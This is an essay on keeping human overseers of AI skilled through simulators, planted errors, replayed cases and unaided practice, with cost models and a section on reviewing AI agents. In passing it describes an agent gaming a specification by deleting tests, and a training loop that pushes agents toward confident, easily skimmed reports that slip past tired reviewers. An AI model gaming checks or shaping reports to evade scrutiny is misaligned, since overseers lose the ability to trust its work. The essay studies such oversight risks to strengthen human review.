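The best evidence comes from medical training. McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies with 633 learners in a meta-analysis published in *Academic Medicine*. They compared ordinary clinical training with simulation that used deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a specific task with feedback until they reach a set standard. Simulation produced better results, with an effect size of 0.71 on a correlation scale. This corresponds to roughly two standard deviations, which is very large for any kind of teaching. The result covers specific skills, such as inserting a catheter, that trainees can repeat many times in an afternoon but might seldom get to do on a ward.

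Simulation training can improve skills more than it improves results for patients. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined 609 studies, most of which compared simulation training with no training. Skills improved by about 1.1 standard deviations and results for patients by 0.5. The training did help patients, but an organisation that looked only at simulator scores would expect about twice the benefit they got.

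One hospital study linked simulator training to fewer infections in patients. Barsuk and colleagues (2009) trained junior doctors on a simulator to insert catheters into large veins. Bloodstream infections then fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use in the intensive care unit where those doctors worked. A comparison unit in the same hospital had a rate of about 5. The hospital did not assign doctors or units at random, but the drop is large and the outcome matters to patients.

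A newer review by Dawe and colleagues (2014), *Systematic review of skills transfer after surgical simulation-based training*, covered 27 randomised trials and seven other comparisons. People who had trained on a simulator until they were proficient did better on real patients than people who hadn't. For colonoscopy, simulator training was as effective as training on patients.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people acquiring a skill. An experienced radiologist or endoscopist wants to keep one for ten years, and these trials don't show that simulator practice alone is enough for that. It plausibly could be, since someone who can learn a task on a simulator should be able to refresh it there. But experts also have judgement built from thousands of varied cases, and a simulator offers only the cases its designers put in. Gan and Gan similarly say that whether designed exercises reproduce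 the range of routine work has to be assessed task by task.

Exercises can be too predictable. A 2013 NASA study, summarised by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, tested pilots on abnormal events both in the scripted form used in airline training and in less predictable conditions. What they had practised didn't seem to generalise well to situations closer to a real flight. Pilots who know that an engine will fail just after take-off practise the response but not working out what has gone wrong, which is most of an overseer's job.

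Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey reported by Halldale, thinks simulators are also too forgiving. They lack real weather, traffic, tiredness and surprise, and pilots don't build the same confidence by training in them. Some of these differences matter less for someone reading documents or scans at a desk, where the simulator can be the same screen and software used for live cases.

### Comparing the four methods

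Replayed past cases are the fourth option, alongside simulators, planted errors and live cases. Britain's breast screening readers already use them in a scheme called PERFORMS. They read sets of difficult past cases, then see how their readings compare with the known results and with their colleagues' readings.

| Method | Cost | Risk to real work | Realism | Rare events | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
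| Simulator | High to build and keep accurate, then staff time | None | Good for procedures, weaker for surprise | Whenever wanted | Immediate and detailed |
| Planted errors | Low, but someone must write, track and remove each one | Small, if one escapes | Real workload, artificial errors | Only those somebody thought of | Immediate |
| Replayed past cases | Low, mostly staff time | None | Real cases without consequences, perhaps out of date | As many as the archive holds | Immediate where the outcome is known |
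| Live cases | Staff time and some lost accuracy | Highest | Complete | Only when they happen to occur | Often slow, sometimes never |

Live cases carry the most risk and often give the slowest feedback, but they come from current work, including kinds of case that nobody has thought to put into an exercise. Where two separate attempts are possible, parallel cases keep most of this benefit and remove most of the risk.

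### What this would look like for people who review AI output

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for people who check AI work: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors that reviewers have to catch, rather than by hours as the reactor rules do. Under an hours-based minimum, a reviewer could spend 60 hours a quarter approving AI output without getting any practice.

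For the software company whose reviewers rely on an automated analysis tool, a **simulator** would be a copy of the service and its review queue. Twice a year, reviewers would spend half a day on it with the tool switched off and changes arriving at the normal rate. They would have to decide what to hold back, what to let through and when to stop all releases. This costs far less than a flight simulator because the company already owns the software. It is also the only one of the four methods that lets reviewers practice taking over from the tool.

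Drills usually fail because everyone has seen them before. If the tool always fails at ten in the morning and the fault is always in the payment code, reviewers will get faster every time without becoming better prepared. The company can check for this by running a new scenario alongside a familiar one. If a team handles the familiar outage in 20 minutes but takes two hours over the new one, it has memorised the drill. Simulators also go out of date, a problem the reactor rules address. A simulator that copies last year's service prepares people for the faults that version had.

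**Planted errors** would go into the ordinary queue while the tool is running. For reviewers of AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest taking analyses that someone has already verified and planting errors in them, such as test data leaking into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test or a wrong sign.

The rate of planted errors needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes a week and one in 200 contains a serious error, or about one every two weeks. Planting one error a week would triple the number the reviewer meets, while still leaving errors in only 1.5% of changes. If ten were planted each week, the reviewer might start to see errors where there are none. Nearly every error found would also be an exercise, which would make it harder for the reviewer to learn to take errors seriously.

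Staff can learn to recognise planted items. The pictures in an airport's library repeat, and planted coding errors may share a recognisable style or always arrive on the same day of the week. To check for this, the company can compare catch rates for new items and reused ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the new items and 90% of the reused ones, the gap is probably mostly due to memory. Colleagues also warn each other, which can make the catch rate for an item rise during the day as it reaches more reviewers.

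It is worse if a planted error escapes. In January 2010, Slovak police testing airport security hid real explosives in passengers' luggage and failed to retrieve one sample, and a passenger unknowingly flew to Dublin with it. A planted flaw in a real contract or real software can also escape, unlike a fictitious gun in an X-ray image. The system should automatically block release of the item until the error is removed. Even then, if 50 reviewers each receive 50 planted errors a year, a removal step that fails once in 1,000 times would let two or three through a year. Planting errors in a copy that can never be released is safer, as long as reviewers can't tell it from the original.

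**Replayed cases** would mix old changes whose faults came to light later with others that turned out to be sound. Most organisations have an archive of such cases, but few use it. Reviewers would judge each case without the tool, then see the answer straight away. Lawyers could do the same with contracts that later led to a dispute.

An archive is a biased sample, however, because it contains only the errors that somebody eventually found. Reviewers may also remember the more notorious cases, and they know they are in an exercise. The mammography experiment showed that people miss fewer errors when half the cases contain one, so a replay set should contain mostly sound cases, even though that makes it slower and duller to work through.

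With live cases, reviewers would judge a random sample of current changes before seeing the tool's result. If the tool then runs as usual before release, these become parallel cases and add little risk. The likely failure is that busy reviewers skip the cases or quietly use the tool. A log of who reviewed what unaided will show skipped cases, and unusually quick and good results may be a sign that someone used the tool.

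### A rule for choosing the mix

Since live practice carries the most risk, an organisation should use it only for what the other methods can't maintain. In practice that means:

1. Use replayed cases for judgement that people can exercise on a screen, especially on types of case they rarely see.
2. Use a simulator for the takeover, and for failures that are rare, dangerous or need several people to act together. Change the scenario each time.
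3. Plant a small number of errors wherever people check AI output for long stretches without finding anything.
4. Take a random sample of current work as parallel cases. If the task allows only one attempt, use live cases with supervision.

The invented hospital had planned 200 practice cases a year for each of its ten doctors, half chosen at random and half from types the doctor hadn't handled recently. It can run the random half as parallel cases and take the other half from its archive. The scheme adds no errors if the hospital keeps acting on the AI's answer in the parallel cases. Two mornings a year with a simulated AI breakdown would let the doctors practice taking over.

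The hospital can also use the parallel cases to check whether the substitutes for live cases are working, because the parallel cases most closely resemble what the doctors would face if the AI failed. If the doctors' results on them hold steady for a year, the hospital can move some of the random half to the archive as well. If those results fall while scores on archived cases stay high, the doctors are getting worse at the job despite the practice, and the hospital should move practice back towards current work.

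## What the extra human work costs and when it pays

Practice takes staff time whichever method an organisation uses, and practising on live cases usually adds errors too. A hypothetical insurer that settles 10,000 claims a month illustrates when practice is worth the time and errors. Its AI currently decides every claim, and staff review the decisions. The AI decides 97% of claims correctly. Staff working unaided would get 93% right and take six minutes per claim.

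### The break-even point

Suppose the insurer gives its staff 500 claims a month to decide unaided, which takes them 50 hours. The staff make 35 errors on those claims where the AI would have made 15, so the practice adds 20 errors a month.

The other 9,500 claims contain 285 AI errors. If staff review all of these claims, the practice breaks even when it raises the share of AI errors they catch by about seven percentage points, because 20 is 7% of 285. Catching 57% instead of 50% would be enough, and so would staying at 50% when staff would otherwise have slipped to 43%.

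The general formula is

rise needed = (practice cases × AI's lead) / (reviewed cases × AI's error rate)

where the AI's lead is its accuracy minus the staff's on the practice cases. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Errors the practice adds | AI errors in the reviewed claims | Rise needed in the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 285 | 7.0 points |
| The AI's lead on the chosen claims is one point | 5 | 285 | 1.8 points |
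| Staff get 250 practice cases | 10 | 293 | 3.4 points |
| The AI is right 95% of the time | 10 | 475 | 2.1 points |
| The AI is right 99% of the time | 30 | 95 | 32 points |
| Staff review only one in five of the other claims | 20 | 57 | 35 points |
| Parallel cases, with the AI's answer standing | 0 | 285 | None |

Whether live practice is worthwhile depends most on the AI's accuracy and the share of its work that people review. A more accurate AI weakens the case for live practice because giving work to people then adds more errors, and reviewers have fewer AI errors to catch. If the AI were 99% accurate, the insurer could hardly justify giving staff live claims just to make them better reviewers. It would have to choose claims where the AI is only slightly more accurate than staff, or use parallel cases, which take only the 50 hours.

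The seven-point figure is slightly too low, because staff would otherwise have reviewed the AI's decisions on the 500 claims. If they catch half of its errors, only 7.5 of the 15 would have got through, so the practice adds 27.5 errors and the catch rate has to rise by 9.6 points.

The figure also leaves out correct AI decisions that reviewers overrule. The AI decided 9,215 of the 9,500 claims correctly. If practice cuts the share of these that reviewers overrule from 1% to 0.8%, it prevents 18 errors, nearly offsetting the original 20. If practice makes staff more suspicious and the share rises to 1.2%, it adds 18 errors, nearly doubling the original 20.

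A seven-point difference is plausible under the assumption in Gan and Gan's simulations that reviewers lose 15% of their specialist skill in each period without practice or training. At that rate, reviewers who catch 50% of errors unaided would catch about 41% two periods later, so preventing that decline would be roughly enough. But the 15% is an assumption, and no study has measured how much practice cases improve people's reviewing of AI decisions.

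An insurer could measure the effect of practice by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 57% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 800 errors in each half, some of which it could plant. Detecting a rise of 1.8 points would take about 13,000 in each half. Practice is much more likely to pay for itself if the insurer chooses claims where the AI's lead is small, but it would then be almost impossible to show that it had.

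### Putting a price on the hours

If the practice raises the catch rate by ten points, staff catch 28.5 more errors a month. Live practice also adds 20 errors, so the insurer avoids a net 8.5 errors for 50 hours of work, or about six hours each. With parallel cases it avoids all 28.5, at under two hours each. Six hours is far too much to spend on preventing a £20 overpayment, but it may be worth spending to prevent a widow from being wrongly refused a life-insurance payout.

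The insurer should also consider using the 50 hours for more careful reviews instead. If a review takes two minutes, reviewing 9,500 claims takes about 317 hours, so another 50 would give reviewers 16% more time on each. If the team rushes its reviews, the extra time may well help it catch more errors than practice would.

Practice can also reduce errors when the AI fails. Suppose the insurer loses its AI for a month and staff have to decide all 10,000 claims, which takes 1,000 hours. At 93% accuracy, they make 700 errors. If years without practice have reduced their accuracy to 88%, they make 1,200. Practice that prevented the whole decline would avoid 500 errors, as many as live practice adds in 25 months.

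So even if live practice didn't improve reviewing, it would break even on errors if the insurer lost its AI for a month about once every two years. If the AI's lead on the chosen claims were only one point, an outage once every eight years would be enough. Parallel cases over those eight years would take about 5,000 hours, or ten hours per error prevented. If practice stopped only half of the decline, outages would have to be twice as frequent for it to break even.

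### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An organisation can do these sums correctly and still end up with reviewers who catch few errors when the AI fails. Gan and Gan show how by comparing simulations of three versions of the software company whose reviewers work with an automated checking tool. The versions differ only in how informative the checker is.

Each company chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes its total cost over the long run. Practice costs money because people do by hand some work that the AI would do faster, and the company also bears the full harm from every error it misses. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Once it has failed, it has an 88% chance of still being down a period later, so failures last about eight periods on average.

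| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker stops routine practice but keeps a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice. When the checker fails after working for a long time, the company's reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no specialist training would catch.

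The reason is that extra evidence helps less when a company already has plenty. On Gan and Gan's scale, the intermediate company's reviewers have 2.46 units of specialist skill. One more unit would raise the share of errors they catch by 6.7 percentage points if they worked with the weakest checker, 2.3 points with the intermediate one and 0.1 points with the best one. During a failure, the same unit would add 11 points whichever checker the company had. With a better checker, more of the value of skill comes from failures, which are too rare to justify the practice.

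This choice is sensible if the aim is the lowest average cost. Over a long history that includes failures, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest. During failures, the company with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%. The gap is widest at the start of a failure and shrinks quickly because that company begins rebuilding skill at once, but this may come too late if the worst error occurs on the first day.

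The pattern of failures matters as well as their total length, and an uptime figure such as "available 80% of the time" gives only the total. In all these simulations the checker is down 20% of the time. If each period's failure were independent of the last, the first unit of skill would be worth the same whether or not the checker was working. When failures last for several periods, that unit is worth more than twice as much during a failure as before one. A cost-minimising company therefore has a reason to wait until the checker fails before investing heavily in skill, which is too late for the first few periods of the failure.

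Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real companies. The direction of the result is more robust, because it holds whenever human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. In their model, this is always true if reviewers may wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound changes. If a better tool helps skilled reviewers most, it could instead lead a company to keep more practice.

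### What a guaranteed minimum costs

A company could instead require its reviewers to be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. This requirement stays the same however likely a failure is. A company that minimises expected cost multiplies the harm during a failure by the chance of one happening, so it has less reason to keep its reviewers in practice if failures become half as likely.

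A minimum level of human skill also gives some protection if errors cluster when the checker fails. For example, a large software update might disable the checker and introduce new faults. A company that had assumed errors arrive at a steady rate would then have kept too little skill even to minimize its own costs.

Gan and Gan calculate the price of the 50% minimum for companies that all start with the same amount of skill:

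| Checker | Lowest cost per period | Extra cost of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | None |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | None |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The first two companies would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, the minimum raises the cost by about 15%, to 0.807, which is still a third less than the intermediate company's cost. So a company that upgrades its checker could keep its reviewers in practice and still have a much lower cost than before, although it has no cost reason to do so.

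The company may be able to catch 50% of errors without giving reviewers routine practice. If it lets them wrongly hold up 20% of sound changes during a failure instead of 5%, unpracticed reviewers catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. The company could perhaps tolerate that many delays for a few days, but several months of them could be ruinous. To keep its reviewers above the minimum throughout a long failure, it also needs the reserve of skill described earlier to cover the time before new training takes effect.

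### Why firms may keep too little practice

So far the company has borne all the harm from its errors and planned for the long run, but real firms often do neither. Gan and Gan also simulate a company with the intermediate checker that bears only 30% of the harm, as might happen if customers suffer most of the damage from a security flaw. This company keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and when the checker fails, its reviewers catch 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making the company liable for more of the harm would correct this, but it wouldn't guarantee the minimum, since the company with the best checker falls short even though it bears all the harm.

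Managers may also leave before the loss of skill matters. If the insurer's AI has a 1% chance of a month-long failure in any month, a manager who stays for three years has about a 70% chance of never seeing one. That manager still pays for the 50 hours of practice out of their budget every month.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, work out what short horizons do to skill. In their model, someone decides how heavily a worker uses AI, on a scale u from 0 to 1. Using it raises output at once. The worker's skill then drifts towards

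(1 − u) × the skill they could reach without AI

so a worker who uses AI at a level of 0.14 eventually settles at 86% of their potential. If they stop using it, they recover half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years.

Caosun and Aral describe a "steady-state loss", in which a worker ends up less productive than before the AI arrived. A worker who foresees this may still accept it, because the early gains can be worth more to them than the later losses. Telling workers about skill loss therefore doesn't necessarily change what they do.

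The "augmentation trap" is a worse outcome, in which the worker would have been better off over their whole career if nobody had adopted the AI. In this model, workers who choose their own level of use can't fall into the trap, since they could have chosen zero. It arises when a manager with a shorter horizon chooses for them, or when the firm ignores benefits of skill that only the worker receives, such as being able to get another job. In one example, a worker planning a ten-year career would use AI at a level of 0.14 and keep 86% of their potential skill. A manager with a three-year tenure sets the level at 0.26, and the worker keeps about 75%.

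Differences in time horizon can matter even more when the AI's output depends little on the user's skill. In that case, workers who start below a certain skill level come to rely on the AI completely, while those who start above it develop fully. A slightly more impatient manager raises that level, so a junior who would have become an expert can end up with no skill at all.

They propose three kinds of remedy:

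- Regular work and tests without AI, and a period of learning the job before workers get access to it.
- Judging managers partly on how skilled their staff are several years later, for instance through bonuses that the firm can take back.
- Arranging the work so that its quality depends on the person. A junior lawyer might write an analysis before seeing the AI's version.

The first and third usually reduce output in the short run, so the managers who most need them are the least likely to choose them. The firm probably has to change how it judges managers first.

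The model assumes a single skill that using AI always reduces, so it leaves out AI tools that teach. It also assumes the AI never breaks down, so skill matters only for its effect on everyday output. An overseer's skill matters most when the AI is wrong or unavailable, so a manager watching everyday output would have even less warning than in the model. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that nobody yet has a practical way to tell whether a particular workplace has fallen into the trap.

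*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to successive groups of recruits in a firm. Savings on wages rise in every version of its model, even those where the firm has stopped producing skilled people, so a firm can't detect that loss from its wage bill. The insurer could add the staff's latest unaided score and the time it would take to rebuild the skill to its monthly accounts. Neither costs much once the insurer runs regular tests.

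Trained workers can also leave, so a firm can't count on getting the full return on their skill, as *Managing the Human Fallback* points out.

### When every employer cuts the same training

If one insurer lets its staff's skills lapse, it can hire skilled people from another, but this stops working when all insurers let skills lapse. Several economists have modelled this problem for entry-level work, where future overseers would learn the job.

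*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) starts from an informal bargain in which novices do experts' routine tasks for low pay because they learn from working near them. When machines become cheap, a novice might want to pay the expert to be kept on. But most novices have no savings, and they can't offer future knowledge as security for a loan. They also can't tell beforehand which experts are worth learning from, so good experts can't charge for what they teach. As a result, experts automate more entry-level work than would be best for society.

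Ide makes a rough estimate of the damage. If AI takes over a share a of entry-level tasks, the knowledge of the next generation is multiplied by

(1 − a × x^(1/θ))^θ

compared with what it would have been. Here x is the share of economic growth that comes from passing on existing know-how, which Ide puts at 65%, and θ measures how much experts differ in skill, set at 0.5. If AI automates 30% of entry-level tasks, the result is 0.934, so each 20-year generation ends up with about 6.5% less know-how. That lowers annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. Automating 5% of the tasks lowers it by about 0.05 points.

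In the 30% case, a one-off productivity gain of 7% disappears within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI. These figures assume that AI only replaces novices, that firms create no new junior jobs, and that AI doesn't speed up innovation, so they are not forecasts. The last assumption is the most doubtful, and a modest boost to innovation would cancel either loss.

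Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring, taxes on entry-level automation, and support for AI that helps novices instead of replacing them. Another proposal is to make AI explain its reasoning in a form people can learn from. A novice working with an expert who relies on an opaque AI learns only to ask the AI, but could learn the underlying knowledge if the AI's reasoning were clear. AI companies may not want this, because customers who learn from the product need it less.

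Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find a problem even without these obstacles to paying for training. In their model, workers learn from the range of tasks they do and later become managers, who use their skill and the technology to create new tasks. The speed of learning is proportional to

all tasks − automated tasks

If an industry has 100 kinds of task and automates 40, workers learn from the other 60. If cheap technology lets managers expand the total to 130 while firms automate 60, workers learn from 70, so automation and learning can increase together. But each firm is too small to affect how fast the whole industry learns, and workers take their skills with them when they leave, so no firm takes that learning into account.

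When jobs offer a lot to learn, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, people learn for a long time and become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next generation to learn from. In the other, people become managers early, with little skill, and create few new tasks. Workers are then scarce and expensive, which encourages firms to automate more. Cheaper technology reinforces whichever state the economy is already in. In the second state, it can lead to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", where firms automate all entry-level work and learning stops.

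Firms' profits are almost the same in both states, but workers are much worse off in the second. Employers would therefore feel little pressure to leave the second state, and healthy profits are no evidence that an industry is still training people.

Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing, at the same rate, spending that maintains the range of tasks. The rate should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. A tax on all AI would discourage automation but also make it more expensive for managers to create new work. A wage subsidy would discourage automation and encourage new work, but firms would then produce too much of whatever people still do by hand. A tax office would struggle to separate AI used for automation from AI used to create new work, since a firm might use the same subscription for both.

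Workers can cause similar harm without pressure from an employer. In *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), AI learns from records of what workers do, and workers who delegate to it add little new information to those records. Each worker ignores this effect on the shared data, so they all use AI too much. In one version of the model, a planner who took the effect into account would cut average AI use from 0.73 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some workers would still depend on AI entirely, because they have too little of their career left to rebuild their skill. The argument assumes that AI needs fresh human data to improve, so it is weaker in fields where a computer can check the answers.

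None of these economists studied practice routing, and their taxes and subsidies would affect it only indirectly. A legal minimum of unaided work, like the one for reactor operators, would require it directly. Every employer in the industry would bear a similar cost, so none could undercut the others by skipping practice. But the rule would also bind organisations that could safely stop work or switch to a second checker when the AI fails, making them pay for a skill they don't need. A regulator could exempt those that show, in a drill with the AI switched off, that their alternative works.

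## Overseeing AI agents whose work people could not do themselves

In the examples so far, people could do the AI's work nearly as well as the AI. The doctors in the invented hospital were one percentage point behind. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own towards a goal, now write most of the code at some companies and run whole research projects. People could still do some of that work, but more slowly. They could not do the rest to the same standard, so it is less clear what they would gain from trying.

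### How much agents do and who checks it

AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

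Agents have moved into research too. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work overall, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. The share was below 1% in February 2026. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, though it did none of it entirely alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This figure counts text rather than useful results, but no one could increase their reading 50-fold in those seven months to keep up.

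Review has therefore become the slow step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. Anthropic also calls human code review a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. OpenAI goes further on security by having an AI scan every change and automatically block any it flags, according to 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. Tibo Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, expects machines to take over checking correctness and security, leaving people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

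People see even less of agents' work while it is under way. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Like the radiologists in Córdoba, these reviewers rarely see an ordinary case. Adding ten random transcripts a week would give them 20% more to read, but it would remind them what normal agent work looks like. It would also test the software's ranking. If 1% of the transcripts it passed over contained a serious problem, a year's sample of 520 would include about five.

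### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. They start from Bainbridge's argument about automated plants and add a way training could make the problem worse.

An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People tire of this and start approving requests without paying attention. They also get less practice at finding faults themselves and fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

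Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve a doubtful plan because its explanation reads well, when an alert one would reject it. If developers count that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely next time. This feedback loop can form without any developer intending it.

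In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. Their evidence for the first half of the loop is stronger on tiredness and over-reliance than on lost skill. Developers' complaints about dull approval work and an early study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI don't show that people now catch fewer errors unaided than they used to. A company could look for the loop by checking whether its agents' reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are moving from human feedback to AI feedback in training, which would weaken the loop but also give people less chance to correct the agents.

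Their remedies fall into six groups, which differ in how much practice they would give an overseer:

| Remedies | Examples | Practice for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Some, in forming a judgement |
| Decision design | Asking for approval only where it needs a person, and grouping related changes | None, but it saves attention |
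| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreements, planting errors | A little, though its main use is to detect weak oversight |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, lessons on which errors to expect | The most |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts, rotation between assisted and unassisted work | Rotation gives practice, breaks reduce fatigue |
| Role design | Choosing qualified reviewers who gain nothing from approving | None, but it lets people use the skill they have |

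Mitchell and colleagues don't say how much unaided work is enough. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise partway through a long plan. To the objection that better tools will solve the problem, they answer that explanations only help people who still have the attention and judgement to assess them, and that no interface can remove exhaustion. This answer is convincing for explanations, but less so for tools that need no reader, such as a check that automatically blocks a faulty change. To the objection that well-aligned AI won't need overseers, they reply that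 nobody has yet demonstrated such AI and that regulations require oversight now.

### Practice for people who review code

Suppose ten engineers at the software company review 1,000 agent-written changes a week, 100 each, at 20 minutes per change. Each could still write a typical change by hand in four hours.

If every engineer wrote one change a week, people would write only 1% of the changes but spend a tenth of their working week doing so. Each engineer could have reviewed 12 changes in those four hours, so the team would review 120 fewer and have to delay them or leave them to the automated reviewer. When agents produce this much, setting the minimum amount of practice as a share of cases hides most of the time it takes, so the company should budget in hours.

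Practice at reviewing takes much less time. The company could withhold the automated reviewer's report on five changes a week until the engineer has recorded a verdict. The engineer would have reviewed those changes anyway, so this adds almost no time, and the report then provides feedback. Across the team, this comes to 2,600 unaided reviews a year. If one change in 200 contains a serious error, only about 13 of those reviews would involve one, so the company would have to plant errors to measure anyone's skill.

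Reviewing may not maintain the ability to diagnose faults, though. Anthropic (2025) recorded one explanation in a survey and interviews with its own engineers and researchers. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and so learns how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less. Some engineers said they occasionally did a task themselves to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it. They were routing work to themselves without a rule, and people with the heaviest workloads probably do this least.

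Live faults are poor practice cases when the AI is much faster. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Leaving this work to an engineer for practice could have prolonged the crashes for days. But the company could save the logs and have engineers diagnose the fault later on a copy of the system. Doing this one afternoon a month would take about a quarter as much time as writing a change every week.

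Engineers could still write a change by hand now and then, in parallel with the agent and from the same description. The company would run the same tests on both versions. If the versions behave differently, one of them has a bug or the description was ambiguous, so the company learns something useful from the four hours of work.

The most likely mistake is having people practise the wrong part of the job. For example, if engineers keep catching planted errors but take longer each year to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, they need to do fewer reviews and more debugging.

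### When the AI does the task better than people could

For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to make some training code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. An engineer who spent a day doing this by hand would learn how to get the first fourfold gain, but perhaps little about the rest. The engineer could still run both versions, confirm that the new one passes the correctness checks, and compare their speeds.

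People can check work they could not do themselves when the claim comes with something they can test. An amateur chess player can confirm a grandmaster's forced checkmate by trying every reply, but can't confirm that a quiet move improves the position.

Research usually falls somewhere between the two. In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Nobody could have learned this from the score alone, so someone had to ask whether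 the method worked outside the test.

For work like this, practice should concentrate on checking:

- **Reading evidence.** The reviewer sees the raw data or the agent's action log first, writes down what it supports, and then compares that with the agent's report.
- **Testing claims.** The reviewer designs a test that would fail if the claim were wrong, such as repeating the experiment on new data or a larger model, and runs it.
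- **Spotting a wrong specification.** The reviewer gets work that meets its written requirements and has to find what the requirements left out. An agent told to make a program pass all its tests could do so by deleting the tests.

Scoring these exercises requires known answers, which are hard to get when nobody can do the original task. The laboratory can plant flaws in verified work or use old results that were later found to be flawed. Neither method measures how often reviewers would miss a flaw too subtle for any person to have found.

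Some questions, such as which experiment to run next, have no quick test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked several models to suggest a next step, showing them only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Both comparisons depend on hindsight and on Claude as the judge, but they suggest that good researchers have judgement worth keeping. Researchers could practise it in a few minutes a day by writing down their next step before asking the AI for one.

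### Whether doing and checking are one skill

A laboratory can drop the doing only if people can stay good at checking without it, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

Several people at Anthropic thought that the ability to check work depends on experience doing it. A senior engineer said he used AI mainly where he already knew what the answer should look like, and that he had learned this by writing software "the hard way". Another worried less about losing the skill than about no longer being able to supervise Claude safely. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". The experiment with programmers learning the Trio library also suggests that doing the work helps people check it, since those who worked without AI did better on questions about finding errors. However, the programmers were learning something new rather than maintaining a skill they already had.

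Being good at a task doesn't make someone good at checking it. The *BMJ*'s peer reviewers found at most about a third of the major errors planted in articles. At Anthropic, skilled engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and a retrospective analysis found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. So practice at doing the work is not enough, though it may still be necessary.

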